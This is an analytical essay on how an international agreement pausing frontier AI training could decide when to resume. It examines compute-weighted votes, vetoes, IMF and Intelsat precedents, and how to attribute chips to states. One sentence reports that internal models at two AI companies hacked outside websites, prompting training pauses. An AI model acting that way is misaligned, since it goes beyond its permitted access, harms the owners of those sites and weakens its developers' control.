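# Who Votes to End an International AI Halt: Votes Weighted by Computing Power and Great-Power Vetoes

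## The decision to end a halt, and the parts of a voting rule

An international AI halt would be an agreement among states to forbid AI training above a set scale until the parties decide otherwise. No such agreement exists. If states made one, they would need a rule for deciding when the forbidden training may resume, and that rule would determine whose judgement of the danger counts. It could give some states more say than others by weighting votes according to the computing power each state holds, reserving seats for technologically advanced states, or requiring both the United States and China to consent.

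### What a halt would forbid

An AI system acquires its abilities during training. A developer runs large amounts of data through a model, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until the output improves. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications the chips perform.

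The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has published a full draft agreement for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a smaller one would need neither. The ban on further training of existing models starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because a developer could otherwise keep improving a powerful old model. These limits are strict enough to stop developers from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's estimate. People could keep using existing AI systems.

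The limits refer to computing capacity, or compute, because inspectors can find it. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and frontier training needs them in bulk. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full capacity. Somebody hiding a cluster just below the limit would need about a week to reach the monitored level of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

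Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁵. They would therefore restrict research into such algorithms, though they admit that doing so is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Unless those restrictions hold, a halt defined by a fixed compute limit loosens as algorithms improve, even if members never vote to loosen it.

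### Why ending a halt differs from starting one

Each state decides for itself whether to join a halt, and a government that dislikes the terms can stay out. Others may press it with sanctions or cut off its supply of chips, but they cannot outvote it. The decision to lift the halt comes after the members have signed, and a collective vote can go against any of them. A government that wants to resume training may have to wait, or one that thinks resumption reckless may have to watch others resume. Lifting a halt only permits training, so a government that opposes resumption can keep its own data centres within the old limit for as long as it likes, but that does not protect it from a model that someone else trains.

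The chips also remain in place during the halt. Under the draft they may run existing models, but their owners cannot put them to the use for which many of them were bought. Each further month of the halt therefore hurts a state with large data centres much more than a state without them. The chips also make it easier to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that a country which decided to flout it might be able to build dangerous AI quickly, whereas if states had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They keep the chips anyway to preserve the benefits of today's AI. A state with a lot of compute can therefore threaten to leave when states decide whether to lift the halt, and it may not need to make the threat explicit.

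If the members keep a halt a year too long, they can correct the mistake the following year. But if they lift it a year too early, the result may be a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) that its makers cannot control, which Scher and colleagues regard as irreversible. Even a lesser error would be hard to undo, because a ban on training cannot contain a dangerous model that already exists. Governments would also have to police the running of models, which is more intrusive.

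Both ending a halt and prolonging it can cause irreversible losses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and people could likewise die waiting for treatments that a halt delays. A halt can also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The case for special caution about lifting a halt depends on how likely one thinks the largest of these losses is, and governments disagree about that likelihood.

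Even if the treaty states in advance what must be true before training resumes, somebody will have to judge whether those conditions have been met. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a record of success over years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. An inspector can't measure whether a consensus is established in the way they can count chips. The decision need not be made all at once, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, pictures the exit from a halt as a series of increases in the compute limit, each with its own decision.

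### Where matters stand

Political support has grown during 2026, though for something milder than a halt. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day (Fortune, 2026) and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. The statement does not describe those means or call for anyone to use them yet.

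The heads of four leading developers followed on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed working through.

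None of this is support for a halt. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international agreements that the essay envisages, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing of models before release, then a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop their own successors. A ban on all large training runs would go further than even the hardest of these. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

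The US government has been even less receptive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes his remark but urges the two governments to discuss the matter anyway. At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

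So far, the only observed pauses are those of companies stopping and restarting on their own. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both paused training on new models and, according to the Center for American Progress, largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. These are small-scale versions of the decision to end a halt, and in each case the company that wanted to train apparently also decided when it could.

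### Five parts of a voting rule

An international agreement would move that decision from the developer to a group of states. Any voting rule for such a group must specify five things: who has a vote, how much each vote weighs, what share of the votes a proposal needs (the threshold), whether any state can block a decision alone (a veto), and what happens if the group reaches no decision (the default outcome).

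Suppose five states have agreed to a halt. State A holds 45% of their combined compute, B 25%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. A and C want to end the halt, while B, D and E want to keep it. In the table, these preferences stay the same and only the voting rule changes.

| Who votes | Weight of a vote | Threshold | Veto | If the vote fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | One each | More than half | None | Halt continues | 2 of 5 votes to end it: halt continues |
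| A, B and C | One each | More than half | None | Halt continues | 2 of 3 votes to end it: halt ends |
| All five | Share of compute | More than half | None | Halt continues | 60% to end it: halt ends |
| All five | Share of compute | Two-thirds | None | Halt continues | 60% to end it: halt continues |
| All five | Share of compute | More than half | State B | Halt continues | 60% to end it, but B blocks: halt continues |
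| All five | Share of compute | Two-thirds | None | Halt lapses | 40% to renew it: halt ends |

The halt survives under three of these rules and ends under the other three, although no government has changed its mind.

Whether a high threshold is cautious depends on the default outcome, though people often propose one because it looks cautious. If the halt continues unless two-thirds vote to end it, the threshold protects the halt. If the halt lapses unless two-thirds vote to renew it, the same threshold favors the states that want to train, and 40% of the votes cannot save the agreement.

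A state can also have a veto that isn't written into the rule. Under the two-thirds rule with votes weighted by compute, the four states other than A hold only 55% of the votes, so A can block any proposal. B, with a quarter of the compute, cannot.

The draft by Scher and colleagues fits the same scheme. Its Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, which decide by consensus, and a proposed change fails if they do not agree.

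### Grounds for unequal votes

One basis for giving some states more votes than others is what they hold. States could vote in proportion to their compute, much as shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. The argument for this is that the holders of compute bear most of the burden of a halt and could do the most to wreck it. But holdings change, and a state could gain votes by buying chips.

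A treaty can instead base voting privileges on status, either by naming certain states or by defining a class such as "technologically advanced" and reserving seats for its members. A named state keeps its privilege until the members amend the treaty, even if its computing power shrinks. A state outside a defined class gains nothing from buying more chips unless they qualify it for the class. Scher and colleagues openly argue from power and convenience when they defend the special place of the United States and China. They point to "underlying geopolitical realities" and add that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties must consent to a change.

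The remaining ground for allocating votes is how much the decision affects each state. Political theorists call this the affected-interests principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If the fear is human extinction, every country stands to lose everything, and the principle supports equal votes, whether per state or per person. If the fear is mass unemployment or attacks on computer networks, some countries are far more exposed than others, and the most exposed may own hardly any chips. State E in the example, with 5% of the compute, would have 5% of the votes under a compute-weighted rule and possibly no seat under a status-based one. If it also had most of the five states' population, counting the people at risk would give it the majority.

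These grounds conflict because the power to break a halt and the exposure to a bad decision lie largely with different states. Powerful states have a reason to leave, and take their chips with them, if the rule ignores them. Ignoring the other states is a practical mistake as well as a moral one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The halt therefore needs the cooperation of countries that cannot train frontier models today. They would have to admit inspectors, refuse smuggled chips and turn away developers looking for a place to build. The central question about any voting rule is whether it can satisfy the states able to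 break a halt and also bind those that would only suffer from a mistake.

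## Votes in proportion to a stake: the IMF model

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and its 191 members vote roughly in proportion to the money they put in. Under these rules, the United States and China have stayed in the same organisation as Tuvalu, with very different numbers of votes. That makes the IMF the obvious model for using compute to weight votes on a halt.

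### From quota to votes

Each member has a quota that determines how much the member must pay in and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. The Fund counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), its own reserve asset. One SDR is worth somewhat more than a dollar.

Since 2008 a formula has guided the division of quotas. The IMF applies these weights to four measures, each taken as a member's share of the total for all members:

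Calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP here is a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for price differences between countries. Openness is the sum of a country's yearly payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which gives a rough idea of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent of 0.95 narrows the differences a little, so a score 1,000 times as high as another becomes about 710 times as high. The Fund rescales the results to add up to 100%.

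IMF members use the formula as a guide when they negotiate quotas, but the final quotas can differ from its results. Japan still has a slightly larger quota than China, whose economy is several times the size of Japan's.

Turning a quota into votes takes two steps. The Fund first sets aside 5.502% of all votes as basic votes and divides them equally, which gives each member 1,452. It then adds one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota. The IMF's own table of quotas and votes from early 2026 gives these totals:

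| Member | Quota (SDR millions) | Votes from quota | Basic votes | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| Japan | 30,820.5 | 308,205 | 1,452 | 309,657 | 6.14% |
| China | 30,482.9 | 304,829 | 1,452 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| Tuvalu | 2.5 | 25 | 1,452 | 1,477 | 0.03% |

Basic votes, which are divided equally among members, make up 98% of Tuvalu's total. The American quota is about 33,000 times Tuvalu's, but the United States has only 563 times as many votes. Before the 2008 reform, each member had 250 basic votes, which counted for less every time quotas grew. An older IMF glossary gives Tuvalu 268 votes, or 0.01% of all votes. The reform roughly tripled the share of votes that are basic and fixed it as a percentage so that it could not shrink again. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, in a report for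 Boston University, examine going further by restoring basic votes to their original level.

### Why 16.5% amounts to a veto

The Fund takes most decisions by simple majority, but major ones need 70% or 85% of total voting power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Changes to quotas and amendments to the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, need 85%.

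When a proposal needs 85% of the votes, any member or group with more than 15% can block it. The United States has 16.49%, so the other 190 members together have about 83.5% and fall short even if they all agree. No other member can block a proposal alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do so together, with 17.5%. At the 70% threshold, blocking takes more than 30%, so the United States would need allies.

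The IMF's Executive Board, which runs its daily business, seldom holds a formal vote. The Bretton Woods Project (2020), a group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, says the Board typically decides by consensus. But the directors know how many votes each of them has, so when a decision needs American agreement, the consensus probably already reflects American wishes.

### How the weights protect themselves

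The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell to 15%, but any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, so the other members can't reduce its share without its consent. They can't lower the threshold without its consent either, because that would require an amendment to the Articles. According to an IMF brief, an amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members holding 85% of the voting power.

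The 2010 reform shows how much delay this can produce. The Fund's governors, who represent all the member states, agreed to double total quotas from about SDR 238.5 billion to 477 billion and to move some shares towards emerging economies. The increase took effect only in early 2016. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to the executive and legislative branches of the US government, which struggled for five years to reach an agreement. The United States had little to lose, because its share of the votes was 16.75% around the time of the deal, according to an IMF document, and is 16.49% now, so it kept its veto. Congress could stop the reform by not acting, so no American representative had to vote against it.

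China has waited longest for a larger share. Aligning quotas with the present world economy would raise its share from 6.40% and lower those of the United States and Europe (Bretton Woods Project, 2023). According to the same analysis, the United States alone blocked quota reform in the fifteenth review, which ended in 2020.

The sixteenth review avoided the problem by raising every quota by the same 50%, which leaves voting shares unchanged, but even this increase has stalled. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, which was too few, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The United States has another 17.42%. In August 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) reported that the Fund had moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. A month before the new deadline, the US Treasury was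 still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

Any redistribution now depends on the seventeenth review, which Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect in 2028. They count American and Japanese reluctance to enlarge China's role among the main obstacles. The Fund's members had promised to develop possible approaches by June 2025, but later postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project 2025). The principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, call for smaller gaps between members' quotas and their place in the world economy, but also for no "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The members no longer agree that the old formula is satisfactory and have agreed to work on a new one, so a member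 that dislikes its calculated share can dispute the calculation as well as the vote.

If a halt agreement copied these rules, the states with the most compute at signing could likewise keep their voting shares after others had overtaken them. Compute can also shift between countries much faster than GDP. The members could avoid this problem by having an official recalculate the shares every year without a vote, but the founding states would then have to accept in advance that they might lose their veto.

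### Intelsat and a proposed successor

Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, used weighted votes for a technology in which one country was far ahead. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes Intelsat's rules in *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by someone who claims no special expertise. According to the survey, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control in exchange for the goodwill that an international body would bring.

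Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes followed each country's long-distance telephone traffic. The United States would have at least 50.5%, however many countries joined. If the members could not agree unanimously on any of fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, the United States needed the support of others holding a further 12.5% of the votes, including at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, which the United States could reach without European votes. The negotiators included this reduction to stop Europe from blocking the project indefinitely.

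Under such a rule, a decision to lift the halt would need the leading state's consent and a little outside support. Lowering the voting requirement over time makes sense for a launch, which has to be scheduled, but it would work badly for a halt. States that thought resumption dangerous could delay it for two months, after which the leading state would need fewer of their votes.

Intelsat also shows that a dominant member sometimes gives up votes. The definitive agreements, which replaced the interim ones in 1973, tied votes to use of the Intelsat system but capped the American share at 40% regardless of use. That share could still deny a proposal two-thirds of the weighted vote. But a proposal could also pass if all but three of the board's governors supported it, so the United States needed at least three other governors to help block it. It probably helped that the first agreements were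 temporary, because replacing them required a new negotiation, whereas IMF quotas stay the same when a review fails.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as the model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The paper calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base" and offers them for criticism. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

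Each member's votes would be proportional to its equity, the share of the project it owns. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan sets aside 10% for all countries that comply with the rules and offers the remaining 23% to other investors. Companies could buy equity but could not vote with it. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the proposal's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The attached draft treaty omits the second condition.

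The omission could matter. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could also take major decisions alone. If other countries bought slightly more than one of those 23 percentage points, the American share of votes would fall below two-thirds again.

For a halt, the definition of a major decision matters more. The draft forbids members to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, and lets the project change that limit as algorithms improve. Its list of major decisions covers releasing and deploying models, amending the treaty and enforcement, but not approving a large training run or changing the limit. Those two decisions are the closest things in the plan to lifting a halt, and apparently the United States could make them alone with its 52%. The other founders could still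 shut down a training run, because the leaders of each would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

### Does owning chips resemble paying in?

The first argument for weighted votes at the IMF is that members finance it. A member pays up to a quarter of its quota in widely accepted currencies or SDRs and the rest in its own currency, and the Fund lends from this pool. If the United States withdrew its quota, the Fund would have less to lend. By contrast, a state contributes nothing to a halt by owning chips. If it doubled its stock, the halt would be no stronger and inspectors would have more to monitor.

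Creditors also have a reason to vote carefully. When the Fund lends to a government that can't repay, its members' money is at risk, and those with the most votes have the most money in the pool. Under a compute-weighted vote, the countries with the most chips would have the most votes and stand to gain most from resumed training, but the damage from a disastrous model would not fall on countries in proportion to their chips.

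To get more votes, an IMF member needs a larger quota, which also obliges it to make more money available to the other members. Under compute-weighted voting, a state that buys chips keeps them, runs existing models on them during the halt, and can train new ones when the halt ends. It would therefore gain votes from a purchase that already served its own interests.

International commodity organisations, which regulate trade in particular raw materials, weight votes by exports and imports rather than paid-in capital, according to Forethought's overview. Weighting votes by trade is closer to weighting them by chips owned than by subscriptions paid. But these organisations give votes to buyers as well as sellers, and usually require separate approval from groups of states with similar interests. A vote weighted by compute alone would resemble a commodity organisation in which only producers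 voted.

The best reply on behalf of the chip holders is that they bear most of the burden of stopping. A state that owns 45% of the compute gives up about 45% of the training that would otherwise take place, and others benefit. On this view, forgone training is a contribution in kind, as real as a payment in dollars. The reply has some force, especially for a state that invested heavily before anyone proposed a halt. It would be unreasonable for countries that give up nothing to keep such a state's machines restricted for decades without hearing its objections.

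The argument, though, favours weighting votes by the training capacity each state gave up when the halt began, not by its current compute. Chips that still run existing models are not idle, so a state loses less than the size of its chip stock suggests. A state that buys more chips after the halt begins knows what it may not do with them, so it has little claim to extra votes for the sacrifice. Even the initial loss could justify compensation just as well as votes. Money would repay the holders for stopping without giving them more say over whether it is safe to start again.

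Another practical argument for weighted voting is that powerful states won't join without extra votes. Forethought's overview accepts that weighted voting makes these states easier to recruit, but associates it with lower compliance and a greater risk that they exploit weaker members. Lower compliance would be a serious problem for a halt, which depends on the cooperation of small countries.

### A compute formula with basic votes

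An IMF-style formula for a halt could replace GDP with compute and use the other terms to correct some of these faults. The counterparts below are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them as a package.

| Part of the IMF rule | Its role at the IMF | Possible counterpart for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, 50% | Economic size | Training compute given up when the halt began |
| Openness, 30% | Dealings with other economies | Trade in AI chips and the machines that make them |
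| Variability, 15% | Likely need for a loan | Exposure to harm if training resumes too early |
| Reserves, 5% | Ability to contribute money | Payments towards inspection |
| Exponent of 0.95 | Narrows the gaps between members | The same |
| Basic votes, 5.502% | Equal minimum for every member | The same, or a larger share |

The IMF's percentages would need to change. Payments towards inspection are the closest item in the table to a real subscription, and 5% seems too little for them. Exposure to harm should count for more than 15% if the halt is meant to prevent a danger to everyone.

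The compression and the basic votes would do less than their purpose suggests. Take the five states from the earlier example and leave out every term except compute. After applying the exponent and setting aside 5.502% of the votes for equal division, their shares are:

| State | Share of compute | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 42.4% |
| B | 25% | 24.7% |
| C | 15% | 15.6% |
| D | 10% | 11.0% |
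| E | 5% | 6.2% |

A and C, which want to end the halt, still have a majority. The adjustment matters only near a threshold. If lifting the halt took 85% of the votes, A, B and C could lift it together with their raw compute shares, which total exactly 85%. With the adjusted shares they would have 82.8%, so D and E could block them by voting together. In a body of 191 members, this small gain would be divided among many more states, since the same basic votes would give each state only about 0.03% of the total.

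The members would also have to choose when to measure compute. If they measured it only at the start of the halt, no state could gain votes by buying chips later, but the first distribution of votes would last as long as the largest holders wanted it to. If they updated the figures every year, the distribution would reflect current holdings, but each new data centre would bring its owner more votes.

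## Deciding whose compute it is

A treaty that gives states votes for compute needs an attribution rule, which decides which state a given chip or data centre counts towards. The IMF needs no such rule for its quotas because each government pays its own. AI chips, however, mostly belong to companies, which often build in one country and rent the machines to customers in another. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), industry's share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

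### Five rules and one data centre

Suppose an American cloud company opens a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips belong to a local company, registered in Malaysia, in which the American firm holds 60% of the shares and a Malaysian state fund holds 40%. A Chinese AI developer rents the whole capacity. Five plausible rules give these results:

| Rule | The chips count towards the state... | Result |
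|---|---|---|
| Location | where they stand | Malaysia |
| Owner | where the company that holds title to them is registered | Malaysia |
| Ultimate parent | where the company that controls the owner, through majority stakes, has its headquarters | United States |
| Customer | where the company that rents them has its headquarters | China |
| Power to switch off | whose government can lawfully order them to stop, and enforce the order | Malaysia and the United States |

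The case for assigning compute by location is that a government can enforce its law most easily on its own soil. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who mapped the world's public cloud data centres, expect states that host AI compute to find it easier than other states to regulate AI systems.

Ownership is easier to rearrange. If the American firm held title to the chips directly, they would count toward the United States under the owner rule. If the Malaysian fund raised its stake from 40% to 51%, they would count toward Malaysia under the parent rule. Either change would shift 100,000 H100-equivalents from one country's total to another's, even though the chips stayed where they were.

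A customer rule assigns compute to the people who use it, which matters if the worry is who could train a dangerous model. But rental contracts can be short. The Chinese developer could also sign through a subsidiary in Singapore, so the rule would need its own test for the customer's parent company.

Malaysia and the United States both pass the switch-off test. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has authority over what happens within its borders, so Malaysia could close the site. Under the nationality principle, it also has authority over its own companies abroad, so the United States could order the cloud company to stop the machines. China could forbid the developer to use the machines, but they would stay on. Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba both already have data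 centres in Malaysia. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) points out that this exposes the data centres to American and Chinese law as well as Malaysian law.

### How far national shares move

Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An October 2026 estimate in its *AI chips*, based on customs records, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* earlier put about 75% of the performance of large clusters in the United States and 15% in China. Its dataset relies on research papers, news articles, press releases and existing lists, so it misses clusters that nobody announced.

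Counted by owner, the American share is higher and the Chinese share lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Epoch AI estimated chip sales from the makers' revenue, then divided the chips among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses Epoch AI's data, credits the main American cloud providers with about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80%.

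The 5% figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power China has. Counting the smuggled chips would bring China's share to roughly 10%.

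Nobody knows what share of the world's compute each customer uses. For the five leading American developers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, but the range for Google DeepMind alone is 1 million to 2.5 million. Chinese rentals are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* excludes what American developers rent and estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of the rest. Together with the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies bought legally, this would give China between about 9% and 50% of the world's compute.

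Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities counted sites instead of chips. Their *AI Compute Sovereignty* covers nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the global market, and shows where their data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their territory run by their own companies. The count leaves out smaller local providers and gives small and very large sites the same weight.

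| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by destination | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Large known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Chips, by owner, without smuggling | about 80% | just over 5% | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*; Epoch AI |
| Chips, by customer | unknown | about 9% to 50% | calculated from the same two sources |
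| Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% | 17% | ITPro |

The United States could lift a halt alone at a threshold of one half or two-thirds, whether compute is counted by location or by ownership. At a threshold of 75%, it would have enough votes by ownership but fall slightly short by location. China would need more than 15% of the votes to block a proposal that requires 85%. It has too little compute by ownership, even including the median estimate of smuggled chips, but might have enough if compute is counted by customer.

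Countries that host foreign companies' data centres stand to lose the most votes if compute is counted by operator instead of location. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these make up 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment is 56%. Counting by operator could therefore cost the host countries about half of their combined votes. This estimate is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is only a proxy for compute, Chinese projects are under-reported, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment.

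### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Even if the members agreed on whose chips to count, they would need a unit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the usual definition:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored with low precision, which is good enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance.

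The formula measures how fast a chip can calculate when it never has to wait for data. In practice, chips often wait because their memory is too slow or because a large model runs on many chips that must exchange results. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of capacity for running models, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. States with newer, better-connected machines would therefore prefer to base votes on the index.

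Electric power is another possible unit, and inspectors could estimate it from outside a building. But using it would give a state more votes for less efficient hardware. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same amount of computing.

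A count of past sales also doesn't show which chips still work. This would matter more if a halt slowed purchases, because old chips would keep their voting weight for longer. So far, Nvidia's total stock has grown so fast that older generations usually make up less than half of it about four years after their introduction. A sales count can also include chips that aren't running yet, because Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

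Errors in compute estimates that hardly matter in research would matter in a vote weighted by compute. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total. That is about as much as Chinese companies own through legal purchases.

Undeclared chips are harder to correct for. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling. If Malaysia's votes depended on its own trade records, it could keep votes for chips that were already in China.

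A government would have some reason to declare hidden chips, because they would add to its votes. But inspectors would then monitor the chips, and other governments would learn how the government got them. A government that planned to train a forbidden model in secret would probably give up the votes and keep its chips hidden, so the count would be least reliable for the chips that most threaten the halt.

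The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would produce part of the necessary register anyway. States would have to monitor large clusters and use supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would then know where the chips were, but not necessarily who held shares in the owner or rented the capacity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry with a unique identity for each advanced chip, and discusses rules under which American companies report large foreign jobs on their data centres to the US government. A customer rule would depend on such reports for its data.

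### Liberia, Panama and the largest ship-owning nations

The closest legal precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), an advisory opinion about merchant ships. The committee recommended safety rules on matters such as ship construction, crews and collisions. The 1948 Convention that founded the organisation, now called the International Maritime Organization, gave the committee fourteen members, at least eight of which had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". The rest had to be other countries with an important interest in safety, such as those that supplied many sailors. The Convention did not define "ship-owning nation".

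When the organisation's Assembly met in January 1959 to elect the committee, it had a list, taken from Lloyd's Register of Shipping, that ranked members' fleets by registered tonnage. Liberia was third and Panama eighth. Foreigners owned much of both fleets and had registered their ships there under flags of convenience. The Assembly accepted a British proposal to vote on each country in the order of the list. Liberia lost by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and the countries in ninth and tenth place got seats instead.

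The British delegate argued that a country's ships had to really belong to it, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety. The American delegate replied that two nations with 15% of the world's active fleet should not be excluded. At Liberia's request, the Assembly asked the Court whether the committee had been lawfully formed.

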